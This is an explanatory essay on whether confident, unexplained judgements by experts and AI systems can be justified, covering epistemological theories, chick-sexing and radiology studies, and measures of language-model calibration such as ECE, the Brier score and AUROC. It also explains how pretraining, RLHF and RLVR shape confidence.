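# Whether an AI system's confident judgements can be justified, and how training shapes its calibration

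## What confidence, justification and calibration mean

A person can judge well without being able to say how, and so can some computer systems. Suppose a radiologist looks at a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and is sure that it shows a cancer. An AI system reads the same image and gives the same answer with equal confidence. A biopsy later proves both of them right. When a colleague asks the radiologist what gave it away, she can only say that the image looked wrong, and the system gives no reasons. Were these two judgements reasonable, or did they just turn out well? Does it matter how each learned to judge? Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, treat these as questions about justification. Statisticians and computer scientists study something narrower that they can measure, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. They call this calibration.

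The radiologist in this story is only slightly idealised. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, showed 200 mammograms for half a second each to 23 breast radiologists and breast physicians, who rated every image from 0 (confidently normal) to 100 (confidently abnormal). Given one image with a cancer and one normal image, the median reader rated the cancer higher about 81% of the time, against 50% for guesswork. In an earlier experiment by Karla Evans and colleagues, described in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, radiologists could tell above chance that a mammogram was abnormal, but did no better than chance when they had to mark the spot on a blank outline of the breast. The ability seems to come from training, since the untrained viewers in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* stayed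 at chance even with unlimited time. Half-second ratings are much more limited than a clinical diagnosis. The 81% figure also falls to 55.5% on earlier images from women who later developed cancer but whose images showed no visible sign of it.

The AI system has no reasons to give because its computation runs through what may be millions of numerical weights, and even an expert who inspects the model cannot say why a particular image led to a particular output. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) borrows the term "inference opacity" for this problem. Some ethicists conclude that a clinician who cannot follow the system's reasoning has no justification for accepting its verdict. The paper points out that human experts' explanations often fail to match the process that produced their judgements, and that people confidently rely on those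 experts anyway. The demand for consistency is fair, but it could also be met by relying less on human experts, whom people perhaps trust too easily.

### Truth, justification and knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of William, who tosses a coin and feels sure, without any evidence, that it will land tails. It does land tails, so his belief was true, but few people would say that he knew. He lacked justification, which is whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold, as opposed to merely true.

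Knowledge requires truth, but most philosophers accept that a false belief can still be justified, as Beddor (2026) points out in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*. A careful radiologist with good evidence of a cancer may turn out to be wrong, but her reading was still reasonable. So the biopsy in the opening example shows whether the two readings were true, but not whether they were justified.

A belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. The eighth-century Indian philosopher Dharmottara imagined travellers who see a mirage, walk to the spot in search of water, and happen to find some under a rock. They had good reason to expect water, but they were right only by luck. Philosophers have argued for decades over what else knowledge requires. Whether a confident reading of a scan is justified is already a hard question, even without asking whether it counts as knowledge.

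A belief can be justified even if the person who holds it has never defended it and could not. Most people believe that five plus five is ten but would not know how to argue for it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as a plain case of knowledge. The radiologist's silence therefore does not by itself show that her judgement is unjustified.

### Reasons within reach, or facts about how the belief arose

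Whether it counts against her in the end depends on whether internalists or externalists are right about justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* lays out the dispute. Internalists hold that justification depends wholly on what is internal to the thinker. Usually they mean the reasons she can reach by reflection, although some include everything in her mental life, reachable or not. Either way, two thinkers who are exactly alike internally have justification for exactly the same beliefs. Externalists hold that justification can also depend on facts outside the thinker's view, above all on how the belief arose. According to process reliabilism, the best-known externalist theory, a belief is justified if the process that formed it yields mostly true beliefs.

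The philosopher Laurence BonJour challenges externalism with a thought experiment. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant, but he has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance, in himself or anyone else. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour expects readers to feel that this belief is unjustified. Amia Srinivasan responds with a case that supports externalism. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, comes home from a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist against Arabs, but she cannot name anything he did to show it. He is racist, and she unconsciously picked up on subtle cues. Srinivasan thinks that Nour knows he is racist and that her belief is justified.

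Both cases involve a reliable process and a true belief, but no reasons that the believer can give. People still tend to judge them differently, and one plausible explanation is that people have all met somebody like Nour but never anybody like Norman. If that is right, intuitions about an AI system may shift simply because people get used to such systems, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on those intuitions.

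Both views face objections. Externalism makes justification partly a matter of luck. Beddor notes that vision is reliable here but would be unreliable in a world full of mirages, even for someone whose experiences were just like ours. Internalists find it absurd that someone who reasons exactly as we do, but is systematically deceived by a demon, should have less justification than we have. Externalists reply that justification ought to have something to do with getting things right. Vahid (2017), in *Internalism and externalism in epistemology*, thinks both camps have conceded so much that pluralism, the view that there is more than one kind of justification, has become a serious option.

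Whether the radiologist is justified depends largely on what else she knows. If her hospital has told her that her past hunches turned out well, she has an ordinary reason to trust this one, even though she still can't say what she saw. If she has no such record, her position is closer to Norman's. A clinician who uses the AI system can have the same sort of reason, and Hatherley and his co-authors recommend giving clinicians information about the system's reliability and known weaknesses. That would justify *the clinician* in trusting the output, but it wouldn't show whether the system itself has a point of view from which anything could be a reason. An externalist can at least ask whether a reliable process produced the output without settling that question first, although process reliabilism is strictly a theory of beliefs and extending it to a machine is partly an analogy.

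### Three things called confidence

It is not obvious where to look for confidence in a language model, the kind of AI system behind chat assistants. The model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by choosing a token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

The first candidate for a model's confidence is the probability it gives to its words. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) use the example of a prompt asking whether it is true or false that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. If the model gives "True" a probability of 75%, researchers take that as 75% confidence in the claim. This measure is harder to apply to longer answers, because the probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities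 of its tokens. Fifty tokens at 0.8 each give $0.8^{50}$, about 0.000014, but this doesn't mean that the model has almost no confidence in the sentence. Researchers often correct for length by taking the $T$-th root of the product, where $T$ is the number of tokens, which gives 0.8 in this example.

A researcher can also ask the model how sure it is. The model samples the figure it states in the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing guarantees that this figure matches the probability it assigns to the answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, tuned to follow instructions, stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Measures taken from the word probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better. These models are small, and studies in the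 wider literature differ on which signal is better. The experiments in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) suggest that this is partly because the result can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers are identical.

Tone is another signal of confidence. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists phrases that convey it, such as "I'm sure", "I think" or "highly likely". In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) add hedging and refusals to answer, and observe that users see only the text, not the model's probabilities. An answer stated flatly can therefore sound certain even when the model gave its words a probability of 0.4. A claim that a model is overconfident is incomplete unless it specifies which of these signals was measured.

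None of them has to reflect a state of being sure, either. Keeling and Street argue that it is at least plausible that language models have degrees of belief, but that the evidence is inconclusive and current methods might fail to detect them even if they exist. A model could state confidence figures that match how often it is right merely by imitating how a well-calibrated person talks. This may not matter much to someone deciding whether to act on an answer, but it matters a good deal to an internalist.

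### Measuring the match

A judge is calibrated if about 80% of the judgements made with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. Calibration is a property of a set of judgements, so a single confident reading of a scan can be right or wrong but can't be calibrated.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, states 90% confidence every time, and gets 70 right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by $0.90 - 0.70 = 0.20$. The usual summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error (ECE), for which researchers sort the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

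$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. The example has only one bin, so its ECE is 0.20. A perfect score is 0.

The choice of bins can hide large calibration errors. Suppose a system gives 50 answers at 60% confidence, all of them right, and 50 at 100%, of which 30 are right. With a separate bin for each confidence level, both gaps are 0.40, so the ECE is 0.40. With one bin for all 100 answers, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 80%, so the ECE is 0.

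The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. In the example, each right answer scores $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ and each wrong one scores $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$, for an average of 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a judge gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

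Suppose the model learns that it is right 70% of the time and says "70%" to everything. Its ECE drops to zero, but its answers are no better, and a user still can't tell which 30 are wrong. The model lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A third model, also right 70 times, could be just as well calibrated and discriminate better if it said 90% on 50 questions and got 45 right, and said 50% on the other 50 and got 25 right.

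| 100 answers, 70 right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always states 90% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Always states 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| States 90% on half, 50% on half | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

A reader of mammograms could also be perfectly calibrated without looking at them. Brennan and colleagues compared 40 images of cancers with 40 normal ones, so a reader could have achieved perfect calibration by giving every image a 50% chance of cancer. That estimate is reasonable, since 50% is the base rate (the share of cancers in the whole set), but it doesn't distinguish one image from another. The real radiologists' 81% is the same statistic as the AUROC, applied to cancers and normal images instead of right and wrong answers, and it ignores any general tendency to rate too high or too low. The experiment therefore showed that the radiologists could discriminate, but left open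 whether their confidence was calibrated.

Developers seldom publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They offer this as an illustration rather than a full survey.

### How a language model learns, and from what

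In pretraining, a language model predicts the next token in passages from a large body of text. The less probability it gives to the token that follows, the larger the penalty. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce this penalty until the model's probabilities come close to the patterns in the text.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people indicate which answers they prefer, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

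Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that has to pass tests. An answer usually earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and training makes attempts like those that earned a 1 more likely.

Pretraining differs from the other two in the signal the learner receives. A correction gives the learner the right answer or the actual outcome, while a reward gives a score for what the learner did. The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) similarly distinguishes corrective feedback, which tells the learner what the correct action was, from evaluative feedback, which might be a number between −1 and 1 or just the word "Good!". A trainee radiologist who hears "that was a benign cyst" has received a correction, but one who hears "two out of ten" has received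 a reward and must try other answers to find out what would have scored higher. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that rewards can also be late, rare or wrong.

When there are only two possible answers, a score also serves as a correction. A trainee who is told that "cancer" was wrong knows that the right answer was "no cancer". With thousands of possible answers, learning that one is wrong rules out only that one. Pretraining also provides corrections, but the answer it counts as right is the word that some author wrote next, whether or not what the author wrote was true.

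## Chick sexers and the justification of a skill that cannot be explained

Chick sexers sort day-old chicks into males and females for commercial hatcheries, and philosophers often cite them as people who know something but cannot say how. Egg producers have no use for cockerels, which eat costly feed and crowd the females away from it. Obvious signs of sex such as the comb take about a month to appear, but an expert can sex a day-old chick in less than a second. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that experts often claim to have no idea how they decide. They look at a chick's rear end and see that it is male or female. One sexer recalled a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." Pacific Standard's *The Lucrative Art of Chicken Sexing* (2018) calls the experts' accuracy a riddle.

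Real chick sexers could say more to justify their judgements than this version of the story suggests. In the story, the sexer is fast, confident and nearly always right, but cannot give any reasons for her judgements. That makes her a purer example of unexplained skill than the radiologist, who can cite anatomy and pathology.

### How sexers learn

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, watched Heimer Carlson, who had sexed some 55 million chicks in 50 years, and interviewed five professionals who averaged 24 years in the job. The sexer holds the chick in one hand, empties its bowel and presses open the cloaca (the vent under the tail) to expose the "bead", a bump the size of a pinhead. Carlson looked at each bead for about half a second, under magnification and a 200-watt bulb. On average, the professionals reported a best accuracy of 99.4%, at about 960 birds an hour.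 These figures deserve some suspicion because they are self-reported, but the sexers were paid by the number of birds they sorted correctly, so someone was counting their correct sorts.

Trainees learned by sexing live birds, which experts then checked. The five remembered needing between six weeks and three and a half months to reach 95%, and two to six years to reach their best, sexing around a million birds a year. They spent most of the later years learning rare shapes, which they called types. One knew of 45 for each sex, and another had heard that there were over a thousand. When a bird was ambiguous, other sexers also looked at it, and if they disagreed, they cut it open on the spot and examined its sex organs.

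The experts checked and corrected the sexers' work, and pay also depended on accuracy. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each error. At those rates, a sexer who was right 98% of the time earned $2.80 per thousand birds, and one who was right 99.4% of the time earned $7.84.

The sexers were well aware of their overall accuracy. Biederman and Shiffrar report no confidence ratings for individual birds, so their study can't show whether the sexers were calibrated. Their habit of calling a colleague over for doubtful chicks suggests, though, that they could tell hard cases from easy ones.

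### What one sheet of instructions taught

Biederman had puzzled on and off for almost two decades over a published set of photographs of chick genitals without finding any difference between the sexes. He and Shiffrar asked Carlson to circle the part that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they saw that male beads bulge, while female beads are flat or concave. They showed Carlson a sketch of the difference, and he agreed with it.

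They then gave 18 of the photographs to 36 students and academics who knew nothing about chick sexing. The participants heard that half the chicks were male, sorted the pictures by intuition, and received no feedback. Those at one of the two universities then spent about a minute reading instructions on where to find the bead and how to tell a male's, which looks round like a ball or a watermelon, from a female's, which looks pointed or flat. Everyone sorted the pictures again in a new order, and the five professionals sorted them too.

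| | Correct on the 18 pictures | Adjusted for how common each type is |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before the sheet | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after the sheet | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | 84.1% |

The 16 novices who got no sheet fell from 59.0% to 54.1% when they saw the pictures again, so a second look doesn't explain the improvement. For the novices who got the sheet, the correlation between their accuracy on each picture and the professionals' rose from 0.21 before the sheet to 0.82 after it. They had started to miss the same pictures as the professionals, presumably because both groups were now using the shape of the bead. These correlations are rough, though, because there were only five professionals and 18 pictures.

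These results don't show that a minute's reading beats decades of practice. The sheet doesn't teach anyone to handle a chick, and none of the professionals had ever worked from pictures. The photographer had also chosen the pictures to show rare and difficult types. With a live bird, a sexer can vary the pressure of her fingers and watch the bead change shape. In one photograph, the camera angle made a female's concave bead look convex, and all five professionals called it male.

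The legend is only partly true. The cue can be described on a sheet of paper, and the sexers knew that they were looking at the bead. Some described males as "round" and females as "pointy". But none of them recalled learning from diagrams like those on the sheet, and for rare birds they matched what they saw to remembered types, probably without being able to write down a rule for each.

Horsey thinks that even this remainder is ordinary. Nobody can say which features they use to recognise a chair or a tiger, and the impression of taking in a whole at a glance is misleading. Fluent readers have that impression about words, but when experimenters asked people whether a word named a flower and then showed them "rows", many said yes, so they must have been using the sound of the letters. Horsey proposes that people pick up cues unconsciously once they attend to the right place, and that training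 directs their attention there. He says the sexing schools point out the cues explicitly, which is hard to reconcile with what Biederman and Shiffrar's professionals remembered. His general idea doesn't depend on that claim, since years of checked practice could also direct attention to the bead.

If Horsey is right, whatever justifies the chick sexer's verdict probably also justifies much of what people believe when they recognise things by sight, so philosophers can't dismiss her case as an oddity.

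### The same sight, but only one justified belief

That causes trouble for moderate foundationalism, the view that some beliefs, called basic beliefs, are justified without support from other beliefs. A standard example is the belief, formed by looking at a desk, that there is a cup on it. Foundationalists argue that without basic beliefs, every belief would need another to support it, without end.

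Vaassen (2016), in *Basic Beliefs and the Perceptual Learning Problem*, sets out the difficulty with an example from the philosopher Jack Lyons. A snake expert and a novice see a copperhead, and Lyons stipulates that their visual experiences are identical. The expert is justified in believing that it is a copperhead, but the novice would not be. The natural explanation is that the expert knows what copperheads look like. But if her belief rests on that further belief, it isn't basic. Nearly all perceptual beliefs involve something learned, including the novice's belief that the thing is a snake, so by the same reasoning almost none of them might be basic.

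Alvin Goldman, the leading defender of process reliabilism, has suggested that the expert's belief can still be basic as long as the processing behind it is unconscious. Vaassen replies with the case of Jerry, who reads in some graffiti that copperheads are copper red with triangular heads, and memorizes this. When he later meets one, the belief that it is a copperhead simply comes to him, and it is true. But he isn't justified, because graffiti is a poor source on snakes. Whether the new belief is justified depends on the old one, even if he wasn't conscious of using it.

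The novices with the instruction sheet are like Jerry, but with a better source. If a prankster had written the sheet and got it right by luck, they would still have scored 84%, but they would have had no good reason to trust its rule. The professionals don't seem to depend on a sheet in this way. So two people can give the same correct answer about the same bead but have different justifications for it. Philosophers disagree about what justifies the professional's answer.

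### A reliable process

For a process reliabilist, the reliability of the professional's eye is enough, even if she is unaware of it.

Vaassen considers a possible defence of basic beliefs, which is that a process can follow a rule the thinker doesn't believe. A child who believes that it is raining, and that the ground gets wet when it rains, will conclude that the ground is wet, even if the child has no beliefs about logic. Adults in experiments can reliably judge whether a string of symbols obeys an artificial grammar without being able to state its rules. Perhaps the sexer's visual system follows the rule "convex means male" in the same way, so no further belief needs support.

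Vaassen doubts that anyone has distinguished such implicit rules clearly enough from unconscious beliefs. He imagines George, who has lived among copperheads all his life without taking any interest in them, but who can tell whether a snake is the same kind as one he saw yesterday. If asked how he knows, George might well answer that the snake is copper red and has the same sort of head, although he had never thought about it before. The sexers who came up with "round" and "pointy" seem to be in much the same position as George.

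Reliabilists also have to specify which process they mean. The professionals estimated that they were right about 99% of live birds. They were right about roughly 72% of the photographs, and they all got the photograph with the misleading angle wrong. All of these are cases of sexing chicks by sight, so whether the process counts as reliable depends on how narrowly one describes it.

The best-known objection uses imagined people who are reliable without knowing it, such as BonJour's clairvoyant, Norman, and Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp. Mr Truetemp has a device in his brain that he doesn't know about, which gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature around him. Neither man seems justified in his beliefs, and the chick sexer of the legend is uncomfortably similar to them.

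Lyons replies that reliability is enough only for basic beliefs, and that basic beliefs must come from a cognitive system that learning and innate constraints have shaped. The sexer's trained eye qualifies as such a system, but Truetemp's device and Norman's power don't. Other reliabilists, including Goldman, have criticised the details of this definition.

The reply sorts the cases correctly, but it is less clear why a history of learning should matter if reliability is what justifies a belief. Suppose Norman had practised clairvoyance for months, checked his results against the newspapers, and then forgotten doing so. His belief about the President might well seem more reasonable, but that may be because he once had evidence that his power worked, which is what BonJour thinks he needs.

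### What the expert sees

Some philosophers argue instead that the expert's perceptual experience justifies the judgement. The chick looks male to the sexer but like neither sex to a novice. But a thing can look a certain way to someone for bad reasons. Peter Markie describes a prospector to whom a nugget looks like gold because he badly wants it to be gold. The nugget is gold, and it also looks like gold to the expert beside him, who has learned to recognise it. Few people would say that the prospector's belief is as justified as the expert's. Defenders of this view therefore have to explain what training adds, and they disagree about the explanation.

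Chudnoff (2017), in *The epistemic significance of perceptual learning*, argues that an experience by itself justifies only those beliefs whose truth one seems to see directly. Someone looking at a dog partly hidden behind a bar seems to see its tail. She also believes its middle has the usual shape, but she doesn't seem to see the middle, so her justification for that belief depends on what she knows about dogs. If the object were an unfamiliar blob, she should suspend judgement about the hidden part. By the same reasoning, a sexer seems to see that the bead bulges, but not that the chick is male.

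Chudnoff thinks earlier experiences fill the gap. He illustrates this with a 1955 experiment by the psychologists James and Eleanor Gibson. They showed people a coiled scribble for five seconds, then asked them to pick out copies of it from a pack of cards that included close variants. They repeated this until each person made no mistakes, without ever telling them whether their answers were right. Adults needed about three rounds on average, and the youngest children nearly seven.

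Suppose a trained participant sees a variant with five coils and judges that it isn't the target, which has four. She can see the five coils, but her judgement also depends on the target having four. Chudnoff holds that her earlier sightings of the target still justify that part, even if she never formed a belief about the number of coils, because they have shaped how she now sees. For Chudnoff, perceptual learning preserves old justification as well as improving perception.

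Brogaard and Gatzia (2017), in *The real epistemic significance of perceptual learning*, reply that the learner gains only a new capacity. Practice changes how the visual system processes its input, and a capacity is not a reason for believing anything. They also doubt that the visual system performs deductions like the one about the coils. When a shape lies half hidden among regular octagons, people don't see it as another octagon, although that would be the sensible guess. Chudnoff had already denied that any inference occurs. He claims only that the justification depends on the earlier experiences, so this argument may not count against his view.

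On Brogaard and Gatzia's own account, an experience justifies a belief if it feels so solid that it would persist even if one learned that it was misleading. The Müller-Lyer illusion persists in this way, since its two lines still look unequal after one has measured them and found them the same. Chudnoff objects that a person's fear of a cheerful spaniel can be just as stubborn and justifies nothing. Brogaard and Gatzia answer that their claim covers visual experience and not emotion. That answers the spaniel case, but not obviously the case of the prospector, whose nugget may look very solidly golden. Their account bases justification on something close to felt confidence, and a feeling of solidity is a poor guide to truth unless it goes with being right.

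Both sides refer to the chick-sexing experiment, but it doesn't support either of them much. Brogaard and Gatzia cite it, along with the scribble experiment, as evidence that people improve with practice even when nobody tells them how they did. The scribble experiment does show that, but in the chick experiment the novices who practised without instruction got slightly worse, and the others improved because they read a fact on a sheet of paper. This gives little support to Chudnoff's view that perceptual learners can acquire facts, because psychologists define perceptual learning by repeated experience, usually a lot of it, and these novices read for only one minute. A better test would be to give people who had read the sheet half a second per bird and see whether they still needed months of training.

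In *Perceptual Learning*, a survey of the field, Jenkin (2023) says that perceptual learning can change what people perceive or how they process or act on it. Chudnoff and his critics may each be right about some experts.

In *Expert Knowledge by Perception*, Ransom (2020) asks what shaped the expert's way of seeing. If background beliefs shaped it, her judgements are only as justified as those beliefs. If patterns in the examples she trained on shaped it, her judgements can be basic, meaning that they need no support from other beliefs, and training gives her more beliefs of this kind.

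Ransom argues that the skill relies on recognising patterns. In one study she cites, experimenters trained people to judge only the orientation of invented objects called ziggerins, and found that they also got better at telling the shapes apart. In another, novices learned to identify owls or wading birds from labels and feedback alone, so they had to discover the relevant features themselves. The sexers remembered being trained in much the same way.

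X-ray technicians are a harder case for Ransom. They handle images constantly, but in one study five experienced technicians were no better than eight novices at finding lung nodules. After six months of training in reading chest images, the same five matched experienced radiologists. Exposure to the patterns apparently wasn't enough, and the technicians needed to be taught what to look for. Ransom suggests that they had been learning other patterns, such as the sharpness and contrast that make a good image. This is plausible, but she acknowledges that nobody has tested whether technicians have that expertise.

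Even when a teacher supplies an explicit rule, Ransom thinks students learn the skill mainly from the examples. She imagines someone who wrongly believes that two kinds of butterfly differ in their shade of orange, but still learns to tell them apart after seeing enough of both. She knows of no study that has tried this. Her account fits the professional sexers, with their millions of checked birds, much better than the novices, who had little except the rule.

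An exact physical copy of a trained expert that came into existence a moment ago would see what the expert sees and make the same judgement. Chudnoff accepts the odd consequence that the copy would not be justified, because it has no past experiences. Brogaard and Gatzia would presumably disagree, since the copy's experience would feel just as solid as the expert's.

### A competent performance

Virtue epistemologists focus on the skill rather than the experience. In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), Ernest Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits *because* of the skill. Sosa counts apt belief as knowledge. Justification is closer to adroitness, because a shot can be skilful even if the wind blows it off course. The prospector's belief is accurate but does not come from skill.

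Some chick sexers classified ambiguous chicks as male to hide possible mistakes. They were probably right about many of these birds without being able to tell their sex. Their success with ordinary birds came from skill, and so did some of their restraint. When most of the chicks in a tray had been one sex, all the sexers reported resisting the urge to call the remaining hard cases the other sex. If they doubted their work, they sorted the whole batch again.

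Truetemp is also a problem for virtue epistemology. He has a stable disposition to get the temperature right, and his beliefs are true because of it, so the disposition seems to be a competence. Virtue epistemologists can reply that a competence has to belong to the thinker and fit in with the rest of his thinking, as a trained skill does, unlike a hidden gadget. On Sosa's distinction, Truetemp has at most animal knowledge, which requires only apt belief, and not reflective knowledge, which also requires a competent view of one's own reliability.

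Neither reply is fully satisfying. It is hard to say what makes a skill one's own without treating implants as a special case, and a surgeon could presumably install a device at birth that a child would grow up using like any other sense. The distinction between two kinds of knowledge is useful, but accepting it means partly conceding that Truetemp lacks something important, namely a reason to trust himself.

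### A record of being right

BonJour and Lehrer would say that an unexplained judgement is justified only if the thinker has evidence that judgements of that kind tend to be right.

Working sexers had such evidence in their pay, so the requirement doesn't count much against them. It does count against the sexer of the legend if she has never seen her results. The requirement also separates cases that reliabilists treat alike. Suppose a trainee has just reached 98% accuracy, but her checker has lost the score sheets and never told her how she was doing. A reliabilist can call her next verdict justified, while a defender of track records has to say that it isn't justified yet.

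A good record does not guarantee that a judgement will be right in an unusual case. Experienced bird-watchers can reliably identify a distant bird by its "jizz", or general look, but they usually want some objective check as well. Horsey describes a crowd that gathered to see a wading bird whose jizz nobody recognised. When it came close, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail.

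The main objection is that the requirement is too demanding. Jenkin cites evidence that infants of three and a half months can learn to tell faces apart, and that pigeons can learn to tell Renoirs from Picassos. An infant has no opinion about its own track record, and it seems harsh to conclude that nothing it believes from looking is justified. The requirement also leads to a regress, because the sexer has to trust her memory and her ability to read in order to consult her results. If these abilities need a track record too, she can never get started, and if they don't, it is fair to ask why chick sexing does.

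One reply is to demand a record only for special skills and not for everyday perception. But that line will be hard to draw if Horsey is right that sexing chicks works like any other recognition. Another reply borrows a point Chudnoff makes in a different context, that a belief can depend on background beliefs for its justification without being inferred from them. The sexer then doesn't have to think of her pay slip at every bird. This answers the complaint that she works too fast to consult evidence, but not the objection about the infant. The requirement is probably too strong as a condition on every justified belief. It is most convincing when someone has challenged an expert's hunch, or when other people have to decide whether to rely on it.

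### What each account would ask of other learners

All these accounts assume a learner who has beliefs, and most of their examples involve people with ordinary visual experience. The accounts have very different implications for a learner that may have no experiences, such as a machine.

| Account | What the learner needs | If the learner has no experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Process reliabilism | A process that yields mostly true beliefs; Lyons adds that learning and innate constraints must have shaped the system behind basic beliefs | It could qualify, if its outputs count as beliefs; Lyons's condition might still exclude it |
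| Experience that feels solid (Brogaard and Gatzia) | A visual experience that feels as if it would persist against contrary evidence | It can't qualify |
| Experience with a history (Chudnoff) | A present experience, plus past experiences that justified the missing information | It can't qualify, however much training it has had |
| Experience shaped by examples (Ransom) | An experience that owes its content to patterns in the examples rather than to background beliefs | It can't qualify in this way, even if it learned from the same patterns |
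| Virtue epistemology | A skill of its own, which explains its success when it is right | It could qualify, if the skill counts as its own |
| Track record | Evidence in its own possession that its judgements of this kind are usually right | It could qualify only if it can have evidence; a record that only its users hold justifies the users |

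## Fire commanders, stock pickers and the feedback that intuition needs

Chick sexers had good reason to trust their eyes because somebody checked their answers. Many professionals who judge at a glance never get such checks, and some who do keep making the same mistakes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Klein had spent much of his career studying experts whose hunches were good, while Kahneman had spent much of his running experiments in which intuitive judgement went wrong. They report that they expected to disagree about many things but agreed about most of them.

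### Good hunches and bad ones

Klein and his colleagues studied fire commanders, who have no time to list their options. The commanders usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. They recognised what sort of fire they were facing, a plan came to mind, and they imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they changed the plan, and they considered another only if they couldn't fix the first. Chess masters do something similar. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a study by Adriaan de Groot in which players thought aloud about their next move. The masters quickly came up with a few very good moves, while the novices considered more.

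Nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers identified the cues by asking the nurses about particular incidents. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The findings held up with nurses from a second hospital, and the researchers used them to create a course for new nurses, much as Biederman and Shiffrar had written a sheet of instructions based on Carlson's bead.

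In the Israeli army in the 1950s, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training using field tests and an interview. He felt that he knew the candidates and could predict how well each would do. Statistics from the officer school then showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. Kahneman still felt that he knew the candidates, and he named this feeling the "illusion of validity".

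Clinical psychologists did little better. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinicians, with forecasts by simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's verdicts, and on new cases the formula was nearly always more accurate than the clinician. Since the formula added no knowledge to the clinician's own, its advantage must have come from applying the clinician's habits consistently. In a later review of 136 studies, mechanical methods were more accurate in 63 and clinicians in 8, while the other 65 showed no difference.

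The evidence that some experts have good intuition is weaker than the evidence that others lack it. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues and a history of successful outcomes, while those in Kahneman's compare experts with the best available formula. A commander could be the best in the city and still do worse than a formula would, if someone wrote one. The fire commanders earned their reputation on real fires, but they had no measure of their errors as exact as a hatchery's 35-cent charge for every misidentified bird.

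### Valid cues and a chance to learn them

Kahneman and Klein adopt the psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as nothing more than recognition. A cue in the situation brings back information from memory, and that information supplies the answer. If skilled intuition works this way, it can develop only under two conditions.

1. The environment must contain valid cues, which are features with a stable relationship to what happens next or to the results of possible actions.
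2. The person must have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

The cues have to exist, even if the expert doesn't know what they are. A burning building very probably shows signs of weakness before it collapses, and a sick infant shows signs of infection. A stock picker has no such cues to learn, even over many years of trading. If public information could predict how a share would do, other investors would already have acted on it and the price would reflect it.

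Kahneman and Klein say the same about long-term political forecasting, but their argument is weaker here. Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein infer from this consistent failure that the events are too complex to forecast. They can't then use the lack of valid cues as independent evidence of why the experts failed. The argument about share prices doesn't have this problem, because it gives a reason to expect failure before anyone looks at the results.

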